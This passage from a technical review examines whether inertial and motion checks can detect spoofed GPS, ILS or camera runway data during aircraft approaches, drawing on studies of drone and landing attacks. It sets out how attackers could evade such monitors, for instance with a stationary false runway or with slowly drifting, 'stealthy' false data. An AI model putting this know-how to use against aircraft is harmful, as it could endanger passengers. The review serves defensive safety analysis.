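| Genuine, but 2 s late | 28–41% | 50–84% | 0.6–3.4 s |

An attacker who copied the aircraft's motion two seconds late did worse than one who left it out. After two seconds, the correlation between the old acceleration and the current one is only about 0.5, so copying the old one adds about as much error as it removes. With a half-second delay, the two accelerations are still very similar, and the strict monitor missed the attack on all four approaches.

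Calm air also helped the attacker by delaying detection. The slowest detections came on the first approach, which began with little vertical movement. The monitor needed 53 seconds to detect a false signal without any vertical acceleration, and an airliner flying at 70 m/s covers 3.7 km in that time.

Gaps in the GPS data caused the single false alert by producing false accelerations for a few seconds. Inside GNSS attributes the alert to data handling rather than to the monitor, but a crew would still have received a false warning. Four approaches are far too few to show whether a monitor could meet an airliner's false-alarm limits.

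The smartphone monitor never uses GPS to calibrate the accelerometer, so a false signal can't corrupt the comparison over time. Without that calibration, however, the monitor needs a wide tolerance. With the published settings, the average-difference test allows a steady error of about 0.4 m/s², which would shift the calculated position by 20 m in ten seconds.

### Monitors for aircraft in service

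Honeywell has developed a monitor for its AH-2000 inertial system that rejects false satellite data, leaving the system to navigate on its inertial sensors alone. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) reports simulations that follow the industry test standard DO-384. The monitor reliably detected sudden position shifts of 0.3 nautical miles (560 m) and velocity shifts of about 50 m/s. For false accelerations, its success rate in the hardest case was 93%, below the required 99%.

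These errors are far larger than the 10 m in the 747 study. Honeywell's monitor uses the satellites' ranging codes, which are much less precise than carrier phase, and its sensors are less accurate than those in the 747 simulation. The test standard also prescribes straight and level flight during the attack, so the results don't show how much gusts would help. The paper mentions that bending between the satellite antenna and the inertial system limits sensitivity, and bending also affects a camera check.

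Airbus uses a similar comparison in its flight-test instruments. Lapeyrade (2025), in *GNSS integrity*, explains that Airbus originally designed the filter to discard errors from reflected signals, but the filter also rejects false positions. In 2025, an Airbus test aircraft flew through deliberate jamming and spoofing at JammerTest in Norway, and Airbus was still analysing the data that October.

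### From satellite signals to images

None of these studies tested a landing camera, so the following is an inference from their results and from the geometry of image motion.

When a gust swings the aircraft's nose, the runway can shift by tens of pixels in the camera image, while a gust that lifts the aircraft 0.8 m shifts it by less than one pixel at 2 km. A camera check would therefore detect missing rotation much more easily than missing travel. An earlier paper by the Illinois group, *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft Position*, already says that the attacker's inability to measure the aircraft's angles helps detection, and it would help a camera check far more.

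If someone replaced the camera's images with a recording of an earlier approach, the recording would show the aircraft responding to different gusts, and the runway would soon be tens of pixels from its predicted position. Artificial images would have to match the aircraft's current orientation to within about 0.1 degrees, because the check's limit in calm air is 3.3 pixels. They would also have to arrive with little delay, because when the aircraft is rotating at 1 degree a second, images that lag by a tenth of a second are wrong by 3.5 pixels.

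A check could look for this lag by testing whether the innovations grow and shrink with the measured rotation rate. With ten images a second, independent errors of 0.7 pixels and typical rotation of 1 degree a second, ten seconds of data would be enough to measure the lag to within about 2 milliseconds. In calm air, with a tenth of the rotation, the uncertainty would be 20 milliseconds. Errors in the camera's clock would also limit the method.

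An attacker who edits the real images has an easier task, because those images already contain the aircraft's motion. But a false runway still has to move with the rest of the picture. If its position comes from the previous image, it lags by a tenth of a second and the same test applies. If the attacker updates the position correctly in every image, the aircraft's response to gusts won't expose the false runway, although the extra processing might make the images arrive late.

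### An object fixed to the ground

A false runway marking on the ground, like any stationary object, shifts correctly in the camera image whenever a gust or the autopilot moves the aircraft. Its tracking error and delay are zero as long as the vision model keeps detecting it. Tanıl and colleagues considered near-perfect tracking unrealistic for someone transmitting a false signal, but a stationary marking achieves it without any tracking equipment.

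| Source of the false position | Does it include the aircraft's gust response? | What the IMU could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite signal following a planned path | No | Missing gusts and autopilot corrections |
| Satellite signal based on tracking | Yes, with errors and a delay | Tracking errors and delay |
| Recorded images | No, they show other gusts | Wrong rotation |
| Artificial images based on tracking | Yes, with errors and a delay | Wrong or late rotation |
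| Edited real images | Yes, if every edit is up to date | Lag, if there is any |
| Object fixed to the ground | Yes | Nothing from the gust response alone, if size and distance fit |
| Reflection fixed in the windscreen | No | Lack of movement when the aircraft turns |

A gust can expose a false runway at the wrong distance because the aircraft's movement shifts near objects in the image more than distant ones. A half-size false runway 1 km away would look like a full-size one 2 km away, but if a gust lifted the aircraft by 0.8 m, the false runway would shift by 1.6 pixels instead of the expected 0.8. That difference is close to the measurement noise, so the check would need several gusts to confirm it. The aircraft's forward motion would expose the false runway sooner, because its width in the image would grow by 3.2 pixels a second instead of 1.6.

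A fixed object has one disadvantage for the attacker, who can't adjust its error to suit the aircraft's filter. The worst-case sequence in the 747 study depended on such adjustments. Putting the object on a moving vehicle would allow some adjustment, but the vehicle's movement would then appear in the image, and the attacker would again have to know where the aircraft was.

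## Why can a slow or stationary deception pass every motion check?

The geometry that lets a false runway on the ground pass the gust test also limits every other check that uses only motion. The aircraft rotates and accelerates the same way whether it is approaching the left runway or the right one, so inertial measurements can't reveal a camera error that stays constant or changes slowly enough.

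### A runway in the wrong place

Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the aircraft's true position, and let the matrix $R$ convert directions from the aircraft's axes to axes fixed to the ground. The database places corner $k$ of the runway at $\mathbf{X}_k$. The vision model, however, has marked a runway of the same size and shape somewhere else. To get from the real runway to the false one, turn it about the vertical by a rotation $C$, then shift it by a constant distance $\mathbf{d}$. The false corners are at

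$$\mathbf{X}'_k=C\mathbf{X}_k+\mathbf{d}$$

The image depends only on where each corner lies relative to the aircraft. If the camera and the IMU are in the same place, that is $R^{\top}(C\mathbf{X}_k+\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{p})$ in the aircraft's axes. The solver assumes that the corners are at $\mathbf{X}_k$, so it finds the pose from which the real runway would look the same:

$$\hat R=C^{\top}R,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{p}}=C^{\top}(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{d})$$

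All the corners fit this pose exactly, so a check on the runway's shape passes too.

The next step is to calculate what the IMU would measure if the false pose were true. Huang (2019), in *Visual-Inertial Navigation*, gives the standard equations. Apart from noise and bias, the gyroscopes measure the rotation rate, which in matrix form is $R^{\top}\dot R$, and the accelerometers measure $R^{\top}(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{g})$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the aircraft's acceleration and $\mathbf{g}$ is gravity. Substituting the false pose gives

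$$\hat R^{\top}\dot{\hat R}=R^{\top}CC^{\top}\dot R=R^{\top}\dot R$$

$$\hat R^{\top}(\hat{\mathbf{a}}-\mathbf{g})=R^{\top}C(C^{\top}\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{g})=R^{\top}(\mathbf{a}-C\mathbf{g})=R^{\top}(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{g})$$

Both results equal the true readings. The shift $\mathbf{d}$ disappears because it is constant and acceleration depends only on changes in position. The turn cancels because it rotates the aircraft's path and its orientation equally. The last step uses $C\mathbf{g}=\mathbf{g}$, which holds because gravity points along the axis of the turn.

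Suppose the vision model marks a parallel runway 400 m to the right of the intended one. The aircraft's calculated position is then 400 m to the left of its true position throughout the approach, but the implied rotation rates and accelerations are all correct. A constant shift along the runway also leaves the implied motion correct. A normal glide path meets the runway about 290 m beyond the threshold, so if the perceived runway is 300 m too close to the aircraft, the path meets the ground 10 m before the real threshold.

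The proof requires the shift to be constant, so a sudden switch from the correct runway to another still fails the filter's gate. A shift passes if it is present from the first image and the filter has no better position to compare it with, or if it grows slowly from zero.

### The four unobservable directions

Robotics researchers call this limit a lack of observability. A quantity is observable if the measurements can determine it. *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2025) defines the unobservable directions using sets of states that no measurement can distinguish. A camera and an IMU moving among unmapped landmarks have four such directions. Three are shifts of the whole scene (north, east and up), and the fourth is a turn about the vertical.

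Hernandez, Tsotsos and Soatto (2013), in *Observability, Identifiability and Sensitivity of Vision-Aided Inertial Navigation*, write out the paths that give identical measurements. When the sensor biases are constant, these paths differ from the true one by a constant shift of any size ($\mathbf{d}$ in the proof) and a turn of any angle about the vertical ($C$).

A landing system can normally measure all four quantities because it has a runway database. This works only if the corners in the image are the ones listed in the database. If they belong to another runway, the system's actual position uncertainty is as large as that of a robot without a map, but the uncertainty it reports stays small.

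Adding more inertial sensors does not help. *Multi-Visual-Inertial System* (2023) proves that the same four directions remain unobservable when a vehicle carries several IMUs. If an airliner has three, they all measure the same rotation and acceleration, which are consistent with the false runway. Voting among them protects against a broken IMU but not against this deception.

A system could also track ordinary ground features, such as roads and field edges, to estimate its position without identifying the runway. However, Huang explains that a standard extended Kalman filter recalculates its equations around each new estimate, and as a result treats only three directions as unobservable instead of four. *T-ESKF* (2025), which proposes a corrected filter, identifies the missing direction as rotation about the vertical. The standard filter therefore underestimates its heading uncertainty,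 because it counts information the measurements don't contain. If it were used to check the runway, its heading error could make it reject the correct one.

Other vehicles also have symmetries. *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* describes a two-wheeled robot whose dynamics let someone who controls its data links change its path without changing the states its operator observes.

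### Errors that the motion does reveal

The proof fails for a tilted runway, because gravity no longer lies along the axis of the turn. If the perceived runway is tilted by a small angle of $\varepsilon$ radians, the implied accelerometer reading is wrong by about $g\varepsilon$. One degree of tilt causes a disagreement of 0.17 m/s², which is easy to measure.

A smaller tilt can pass as accelerometer bias. In *Unobservable Directions of VINS Under Special Motions*, Wu and Roumeliotis (2016) prove that pitch and roll also become unobservable to a vision-aided inertial navigation system (VINS) if the vehicle doesn't rotate and its accelerometer biases are unknown. Rotation can in principle distinguish tilt from bias, because a bias turns with the aircraft and gravity does not. In practice, turning the aircraft by one degree changes the disagreement by less than 2% of its size, so the small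 rotations of a normal approach reveal little.

The quality of the accelerometers therefore determines how much tilt can stay hidden. *Inertial sensors technologies for navigation applications* (El-Sheimy and Youssef, 2020) gives biases of less than 100 millionths of $g$ for navigation-grade accelerometers and 1 to 5 thousandths of $g$ for tactical-grade ones. A bias of 100 millionths of $g$ can hide a tilt of 0.006 degrees, which changes the calculated height by 0.2 m at a distance of 2 km. A bias of 5 thousandths of $g$ can hide a tilt of 0.29 degrees, which changes the height by 10 m at the same distance.

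A runway of the wrong size makes the calculated speed wrong. If the false runway is 10% smaller than the real one in every dimension, calculated distances are about 11% too large, and an aircraft flying at 70 m/s appears to fly at 78 m/s. The accelerometers can't detect this while the speed is steady, because the acceleration is zero at either speed. Wu and Roumeliotis prove that the problem extends to any constant acceleration, measured in the vehicle's own axes, if the accelerometer bias is unknown. For example, if the aircraft slows at 0.5 m/s², the calculated deceleration is 0.56 m/s², and a bias of nearly 6 thousandths of $g$ would explain the difference. A navigation-grade accelerometer could not have a bias that large, but a poor tactical-grade one might come close.

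Gusts help because they make the acceleration vary, which a constant bias can't imitate. In calm air, the system needs an independent speed or distance. *Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2021), a paper on robot navigation, adds a range sensor so that the vehicle can find its scale without accelerating, because scale errors can be "catastrophic" for a robot's planning and control. An airliner already gets a speed from its inertial system. El-Sheimy and Youssef put the drift of a navigation-grade system at one nautical mile an hour, or about 0.5 m/s. At 70 m/s, an error of that size could hide a size error of 0.7%, which corresponds to 14 m of range at 2 km. Airspeed is a much worse substitute, because an unknown headwind of 10 m/s would hide a size error of about 14%.

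To detect a turn about the vertical, the system needs a heading that doesn't come from the camera. All headings are equivalent in the proof because it leaves out the Earth's rotation, which is too slow for a cheap gyroscope to measure. The Earth turns at 15 degrees an hour, and a navigation-grade gyroscope can measure this because it drifts by less than 0.01 degrees an hour, according to El-Sheimy and Youssef. At a latitude of 45 degrees, a stationary aircraft with such gyroscopes can find north to within about 0.05 degrees before take-off, and the drift adds only 0.03 degrees over three hours. If the camera then reports a runway turned by 1 degree, the two headings differ by about ten times the gyroscopes' error. With a tactical-grade gyroscope that drifts by 1 degree an hour, the error in north would be more than 5 degrees, so the same false runway would pass.

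These extra measurements cannot detect the constant shift. A runway of the right size, at the right angle and on level ground, is consistent with the accelerometer, gyroscope, speed and heading measurements wherever it is.

### How far a slow drift can go

A deception can also start at the correct position and move away from it gradually. Suppose the false position accelerates away from the true one at a rate $a$ that is too small for the check to notice. After a time $t$, the shift is

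$$s=\tfrac12at^2$$

| Unnoticed acceleration | Shift after 10 s | Shift after 100 s | Comparable accelerometer bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s² | 0.5 m | 50 m | Best tactical grade |
| 0.001 m/s² | 5 cm | 5 m | Upper limit of navigation grade |
| 0.0001 m/s² | 5 mm | 0.5 m | Good navigation grade |

Ten times the duration gives a hundred times the shift, so the length of the approach matters more than any other number here. This is also why a few more seconds made the worst-case attack on the simulated 747 much more dangerous.

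On a real approach, the autopilot corrects for the false drift, so the aircraft accelerates away from the centreline at, say, 0.001 m/s². The accelerometers measure this acceleration, but a bias of about 100 millionths of $g$ would give the same reading. After 100 seconds, the aircraft is 5 m off the centreline and moving sideways at 0.1 m/s. At 2 km, that speed shifts the example camera's image by a tenth of a pixel per second.

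An attacker could achieve a larger shift than the table shows, because accelerometer bias is only one of the errors that can hide a slow deception. An uncertainty of 0.1 m/s in the starting speed allows another 10 m over 100 seconds. A gyroscope's drift also gradually tilts the calculated vertical, so that part of gravity appears as sideways acceleration. If the drift rate is $\omega_b$, in radians a second, the resulting position error is about $g\omega_bt^3/6$. Over 100 seconds that is 8 cm for a navigation-grade drift of 0.01 degrees an hour, but 8 to 79 m for El-Sheimy and Youssef's tactical-grade range of 1 to 10 degrees an hour.

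The figure can also be smaller if the filter uses satellite positions, while they are still available, to measure the biases and subtract them. This calibration helps only if it happens before the deception begins. According to Inside GNSS's *The Inertialist*, combining an IMU with other sensors can ideally reduce its biases to their instability, the small part that keeps wandering. This can raise a tactical-grade unit's accuracy by a whole grade. The amount of drift that can stay hidden therefore depends on calibration as well as the sensor's grade.

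Hernandez and colleagues study biases that change slowly, as real ones do. More false paths then agree with the measurements than when the biases are constant, including some with a slight tilt or a wrong scale. The team proves that these extra errors are bounded, and that the bounds shrink as the biases become steadier and the vehicle's motion more varied. A calm, straight approach therefore leaves more room for error than a bumpy one. The constant shift and the turn about the vertical have no such bound.

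### Strict and approximate stealthiness

A better test might still catch a deception that passes one gate. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, use a definition of undetectability that covers every possible detector. At each moment, they compare the probability that the detector raises an alarm during an attack, $p^{TD}$, with the probability that it raises one without an attack, $p^{FA}$.

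- An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector ever has $p^{TD}>p^{FA}$.
- An attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector ever has $p^{TD}>p^{FA}+\epsilon$.

A detector that ignores its data and raises an alarm at random 1% of the time has a detection rate $p^{TD}$ and a false-alarm rate $p^{FA}$ of 1%. No detector with the same false-alarm rate detects a strictly stealthy attack more often. If an attack lets $p^{TD}$ exceed $p^{FA}$ by at most $\epsilon = 0.02$, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate detects it at most 3% of the time.

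Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, connect the definition to the data that the detector receives. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the probability distribution of the whole sequence of measurements in normal operation, and $\mathbf{Q}$ the distribution during the attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $KL(\mathbf{Q}\|\mathbf{P})$, measures how much the two differ. The attack is strictly stealthy if and only if the divergence is always zero, and it is $\epsilon$-stealthy if

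$$KL(\mathbf{Q}\|\mathbf{P})\le\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

This condition is demanding. Suppose an attack adds a steady disagreement of $r$ standard deviations to each of $n$ independent innovations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the divergence is $nr^2/2$. With ten images a second for 100 seconds and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the condition holds only if $r$ is below about 0.0045. For the standard deviation of 0.7 pixels in the earlier example, that limit is about 0.003 pixels. A steady disagreement of 0.01 pixels would pass any practical gate but fail this condition.

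The shifted runway adds nothing to the disagreement between the camera and the IMU, so $r$ is zero. If the false runway also looks like the real one, and the check has no earlier position to compare it with, the two distributions are identical and the deception is strictly stealthy. In that case, a longer window or a better-trained detector can't detect the shift, because the data contain no trace of it.

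Khazraei and Pajic prove that a growing deception can cause an arbitrarily large deviation with an arbitrarily small $\epsilon$ under two conditions. With the controller running, small differences in the vehicle's starting state must die out quickly, and without corrections they must keep growing. An aircraft on approach roughly meets both conditions. Its autopilot removes small offsets, but an uncorrected bank of 0.1 degrees would carry it about 86 m sideways in 100 seconds.

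The theorem assumes that the attacker controls every sensor, knows the vehicle's dynamics and state exactly, and has unlimited time. A smaller starting error is harder to detect but takes longer to have an effect, and an approach lasts only about 150 seconds. The proof also depends on noise, because without it even the smallest change would in theory be detectable.

An earlier paper, *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022), extends the theory to vehicles that steer by camera. It shows that the damage depends on how fast the vehicle diverges without control, and that the attack is stealthier when the controller corrects errors faster. A better autopilot can therefore make this kind of deception harder to detect. The paper also notes that the attacker may have to falsify other sensors as well as the images.

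### A simulated drone

Khazraei, Meng and Pajic tested the idea on a simulated quadcopter with a downward-facing camera. In one task, the drone had to land on a square marker on top of a moving ground vehicle. In the other, it had to follow the vehicle around a square route. The drone calculated its own state from an IMU and GPS, and its position relative to the marker from the camera.

The study assumed an attacker inside the drone's communication network who could read and replace both the images and the other sensor data, and who had a model of how the drone flies. To avoid detection, the attacker had to make the difference between the real and reported paths change over time according to the drone's own dynamics, and keep the images and sensor data consistent with the same false path.

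The team used two detectors, both set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. One was a chi-square test on the innovations of an extended Kalman filter, the same kind of test as a landing filter's gate. The other was a long short-term memory (LSTM) neural network, which learns patterns in sequences.

In the landing task, the attack moved the drone about 1 m away from the marker. In the tracking task, it moved the drone up to 3 m off course, at which point the ground vehicle left the camera's view and the team stopped the attack. Over ten runs of each task, both detectors raised alarms about 1% of the time during the attack, the same as without one. When the team made the initial error ten times larger, the chi-square test's detection rate rose to 26% in the tracking task and 55% in the landing task, and the LSTM's rose to 55% in tracking and 79% in landing.

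The attack failed when the team falsified the images but not the GPS and IMU data. The table shows how often each detector then raised an alarm. The paper's captions and text are inconsistent about which task each set of results comes from.

| Displacement | First set: chi-square | First set: LSTM | Second set: chi-square | Second set: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | – | – | 17% | 17% |
| 0.2 m | 1% | 5% | 33% | 33% |
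| 0.3 m | – | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0.4 m | 79% | 42% | 65% | 64% |
| 0.5 m | – | – | 81% | 67% |
| 0.6 m | 100% | 100% | – | – |

So the stealthy attack required control of both the images and the other sensors, which someone who can only paint or project something on the ground doesn't have. But an airliner may be vulnerable even if nobody can reach its IMU. Khazraei and colleagues attribute the alarms to a conflict between the images and sensor data based on the drone's true position. GPS measured that position, and an airliner has no such measurement if it is relying on its camera because satellite navigation has failed. Its IMU would still expose a false position that moved too abruptly, but not a constant shift.

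Each task was also simulated only ten times, and neither detector was a cumulative-sum test, which is better at finding small, steady errors. Such a test might have caught the simulated attack, which only approximated the formal definition, but it would do no better than the other detectors against an attack that met the definition exactly.

### What a trusted position adds

All these limits apply to checks that use motion alone. *T-ESKF* states that the four directions are unobservable "in the absence of absolute information". Huang writes that the errors of visual-inertial navigation can grow without limit unless the system uses global information, such as GPS or an existing map, or recognises a place it has been before. A single independent measurement of position removes the symmetry, because that measurement changes when the aircraft's position changes.

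How much an independent position helps depends on its accuracy. If its error has a standard deviation of 10 m and the gate is set at four standard deviations, a shift of up to about 40 m can pass. The check would then catch a shift to a parallel runway 400 m away, but it could miss one that puts the aircraft off the side of a runway 45 m wide.

The most readily available source is an inertial position that starts from the last good satellite fix and is never corrected by the camera. If its error grows at El-Sheimy and Youssef's figure of one nautical mile an hour, it reaches 200 m after about six and a half minutes. From then on, the position can't reliably show which of two runways 400 m apart the aircraft is approaching. After 30 minutes the error is about 930 m, and some receivers in IATA's data took longer than that to recover from interference. A system that calibrated its sensors before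 the satellites failed should drift more slowly at first.

Among other sources, an altimeter limits only a false height, and the ILS localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, only a sideways shift. Landmarks away from the airport can limit the error in all three directions if the system has a map of them, and someone who places a false runway on the ground would not normally alter the surrounding roads and rivers. But the landmarks appear in the same camera's images, so an attacker who controls the images could falsify them too.

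Between fixes, the drift calculation becomes useful again. Suppose a trusted fix is accurate to within $e_0$, the speed at that moment is accurate to within $v_0$, and the check would notice any false acceleration greater than $a$. The hidden error after a time $t$ is then at most

$$e(t)=e_0+v_0t+\tfrac12at^2$$

The hidden error is bounded as long as the three limits hold. With a fix accurate to 5 m, a speed accurate to 0.1 m/s and an unnoticed acceleration of 0.001 m/s², the error can reach 20 m after 100 seconds. If a new fix arrives every 20 seconds, the error stays within about 7 m.

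## What happened when researchers tested attacks designed to look consistent over time?

Only a few researchers have tested attacks that stay smooth and consistent over time on vehicles that steer by camera. They mostly used small drones or simulations, and the systems they tested usually didn't compare the camera with inertial sensors. A runway approach differs from these tests in distance, speed and equipment, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to an airliner.

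### Drones that follow a person

Some consumer drones follow a person at a fixed distance. The user selects the person in one image, and a tracking model draws a box around the same person in each later image. If the box shrinks, the drone flies forward until the box regains its original size.

*FlyTrap*, a study from the University of California, Irvine, exploited this rule with a patterned umbrella. When the person being followed pointed the umbrella at the drone, the tracker put its box around a small part of the pattern, and the drone moved closer to compensate. A box half the correct size brings the drone to roughly half its original distance.

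The team first assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the tracking model. They built a drone that could run four trackers but, for safety, did not fly it. Instead, an experimenter carried it towards the umbrella until the box reached its original size, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 m. The drone ended within 9 m of the umbrella in every run and within 6 m in nearly every run. Those limits are easy to meet because some runs started within them, and reaching 0.5 m is a stricter test. With two of the trackers, the team also tried patterns designed to keep working at close range. These brought the drone within 0.5 m in every run, while the other patterns never did.

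The team then flew three commercial drones without knowing how their trackers worked, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

These flights show that a false tracking box can steer a real drone, but they didn't include the version of the attack designed to pass consistency checks. Only one umbrella worked on the commercial drones, and it had a simpler pattern. The team suspects that the two lighter drones lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has.

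The close-range patterns depended heavily on knowledge of the tracker. On recorded video, their average success score was 53.6% against the trackers they targeted, but only 4.0% against other trackers. The simpler patterns did better against trackers they did not target, scoring 13.1%.

### What the consistency checks detected

The team tested PercepGuard, VOGUES and VisionGuard, which earlier sections describe. It ran the first two on recorded video, using one attack that ignored consistency and another that kept the false box or body pose plausible over time. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers.

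| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Harmless umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignored consistency | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed to look consistent | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard checked the boxes from the last ten images and raised an alarm if they didn't change the way a pedestrian's would. A small box with a person's proportions passed this check, even though it gave the wrong distance. PercepGuard used only the boxes in this experiment, not the vehicle speed that had made it harder to deceive in road tests.

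The VOGUES result is harder to interpret. The defence still raised alarms in more than half of cases, but it did so even more often for a harmless umbrella. An operator who wanted to allow umbrellas would have to relax its limits, and the attack would then usually pass too. The team also had to adapt VOGUES to follow a single object and train a replacement for a network its developers had not released, so the original system might have performed differently.

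The team tested VisionGuard, which looks for uneven vehicle motion, in a drone simulator. They fitted the detector to one normal flight, then tested it on another normal flight and one attack, each about 13 seconds long. The detector missed the attack at every setting, including settings that caused false alarms in the normal flight. One attack is little evidence for a detection rate, but the detector clearly failed because the tracker's false output changed smoothly, so the drone moved smoothly too.

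The researchers also argue that the attack could pass PhyScout and PhySense, a defence that checks an object's shape, texture and behaviour. They did not run either one, so how well the two would perform against this attack is unknown.

Making the attack look consistent reduced its effect only slightly. Against the most vulnerable tracker, the success score fell from 78.7% to 76.8% when the team designed the attack to pass PercepGuard, and to 69.4% when they designed it to pass VOGUES. But the attacker needed to know about the defence as well as the tracker.

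None of these defences tested whether the person's apparent distance fitted the drone's measured motion. Such a test would help only partly, because people move. If a drone flies forward at 5 m/s and the box stays the same size, the person could be running away at the same speed.

### A projected video that imitated motion

In a work-in-progress paper for a vehicle security symposium, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) attacked a drone's estimate of its own position. They targeted ORB-SLAM3, open-source software that maps visible features and uses the map to locate the camera. The software can also use inertial measurements, but they tested it with a camera alone. The attack, called Phantom Path, assumes the attacker knows the drone's route and software and can project moving patterns onto a surface in front of the drone.

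In the first test, a stationary camera faced a screen playing a video 0.8 to 1.3 m away for 30 seconds. The software calculated that the camera had moved by as much as 252 m. In a simulation of the same arrangement, the largest error was 125 m. The error depended on how much of the view the screen filled, because the software could use the real surroundings when more of them were visible. For one pattern in the simulation, the error fell from 81 m when the screen filled 54% of the view to 13 m at 46%, although at 46% the software also lost track of the camera's position partway through.

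Even a cheap IMU should have exposed the largest error. The camera was stationary, but to move 252 m from rest in 30 seconds, it would have had to accelerate at 0.56 m/s² or more at some point. That acceleration is more than ten times the bias of a poor tactical-grade accelerometer and over 500 times the upper limit on bias for a navigation-grade one.

The second test put the software in control of a simulated drone in a warehouse. The drone started 60 m from a large screen and had to fly towards it at a height of 3 m. The video made the software calculate that the drone was too high, so the controller steered it down. With the largest screen, 9 m by 12 m, the drone ended about 70 m below its starting point, although the paper's conclusion gives about 60 m. A real drone would have hit the floor after descending 3 m, so the 70 m measures how far the control loop could go wrong in a simplified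 simulation.

A false acceleration of only 0.04 m/s² could build up an error of 70 m over the whole 60-second run. A navigation-grade IMU would still reveal it easily, but a poor tactical-grade accelerometer can have a bias about that large. The drone probably made much of its descent in less time, which would require a larger acceleration.

Ebine and colleagues propose two defences but tested neither: adding an IMU and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, or removing moving objects from the images before the software uses them. Extra sensors shorten a small drone's flight time, but an airliner already carries an IMU. Removing moving objects would not help against a false runway that stays still.

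### Two earlier studies

In 2022, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues, in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, tested whether fixed patterns could mislead visual odometry, which estimates a camera's movement by comparing successive images. They had full access to the model, TartanVO, and gave it the true distance the camera moved between images, which a real vehicle could estimate from its speed.

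The main tests used computer-generated flights past a building with a pattern 30 m square on its side. On flights the team had not used to design the pattern, it raised the position error after 10 m from about 26% of the distance travelled to 61%. The pattern filled about 22% of the image on average. When a smaller one filled 7.5%, the error was 31%, only 1.2 times the error without an attack. The team also added a pattern by computer to recordings from a real indoor drone. After about 1.6 m of flight, the error on new recordings was 19%, compared with about 15% without the pattern.

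In a closed-loop simulation, the estimates steered the vehicle for 45 m at 5 m/s. Under attack, the error reached about 32 m, or 71% of the distance, but this was only 1.12 times the error of about 28 m without an attack. The system had no inertial check, and one tight enough to catch the attack would also have rejected the camera during normal flight. Over the nine seconds, the error under attack corresponds to a steady false acceleration of about 0.8 m/s², and the ordinary error to about 0.7 m/s².

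The earliest of the four studies, *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems* (2019), involved no camera, but it is the only one in which an aircraft landed on a runway. Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues assumed an attacker who could transmit false ILS signals and track the aircraft's position, for example from the aircraft's own broadcasts. The attacker adjusted the false guidance as the aircraft moved, so the cockpit indicator responded to each correction as a pilot would expect.

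The team tested real handheld receivers in the laboratory. For closed-loop tests, it used the automatic landing feature of X-Plane, a professional flight simulator, and ran five landings at each setting. When the false signal shifted the centreline by 0.5 degrees, the aircraft touched down about 18 m to the side, close to the runway's edge. Shifts of 1 and 1.5 degrees moved the touchdown point about 35 m and 52 m to the side.

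Lowering the glide path by 0.1 degrees made the aircraft land almost 800 m beyond the touchdown zone. That change moves the path by only about half a metre at the threshold, so most of the 800 m probably came from how the simulated autopilot handled the end of the landing. The sideways results are easier to explain by geometry, so they are a better guide to other aircraft.

The team watched the instruments and the flight path for sudden changes and saw none, but did not compare the radio guidance with inertial data. At the smallest setting, the two would have differed by little more than the inertial system's own error. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s along a line 0.5 degrees from the centreline moves sideways at 0.6 m/s, while the false signal shows no sideways movement. A navigation-grade inertial system can be wrong by about 0.5 m/s. At 1.5 degrees, the sideways speed is 1.8 m/s and the disagreement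 is much clearer.

A landing camera that calculated its own orientation would provide more evidence than the radio signal, because a false runway turned by 0.5 degrees would also conflict with the heading from a navigation-grade inertial system.

### Tests on runway vision systems

A limited search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no test of a motion check against an attack on a runway vision system. One may exist elsewhere, but the closest published work covers only part of the problem.

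In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested three monitors for a runway detector. The first checks that the aircraft's position and orientation are within the detector's design range, which covers distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (150 m to 5.6 km) from the runway. The second checks for images with unusual brightness, colour or detail, and the third for unusual activity inside the neural network. They used 2,212 synthetic images and 15 degraded versions of each, with effects such as fog, blur and noise.

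The first monitor uses navigation data but never compares it with where the detector found the runway, so an image with a false runway would pass if the aircraft was in a normal position. Dario and colleagues mention deliberate attacks as a known cause of errors and list consistency over time as a way to catch errors. In their experiment, however, they judged each image separately and included neither attacks nor checks for consistency over time.

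Other runway studies have similar gaps. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* tested its single-image check against an imitation of a natural detector mistake. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on a new version of the runway dataset, mentions work that uses formal verification to guarantee the robustness of networks that mark keypoints for aircraft pose estimation. Such a guarantee covers the vision model but not a motion check that runs after it. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to attacks as one of three significant challenges for runway detectors.

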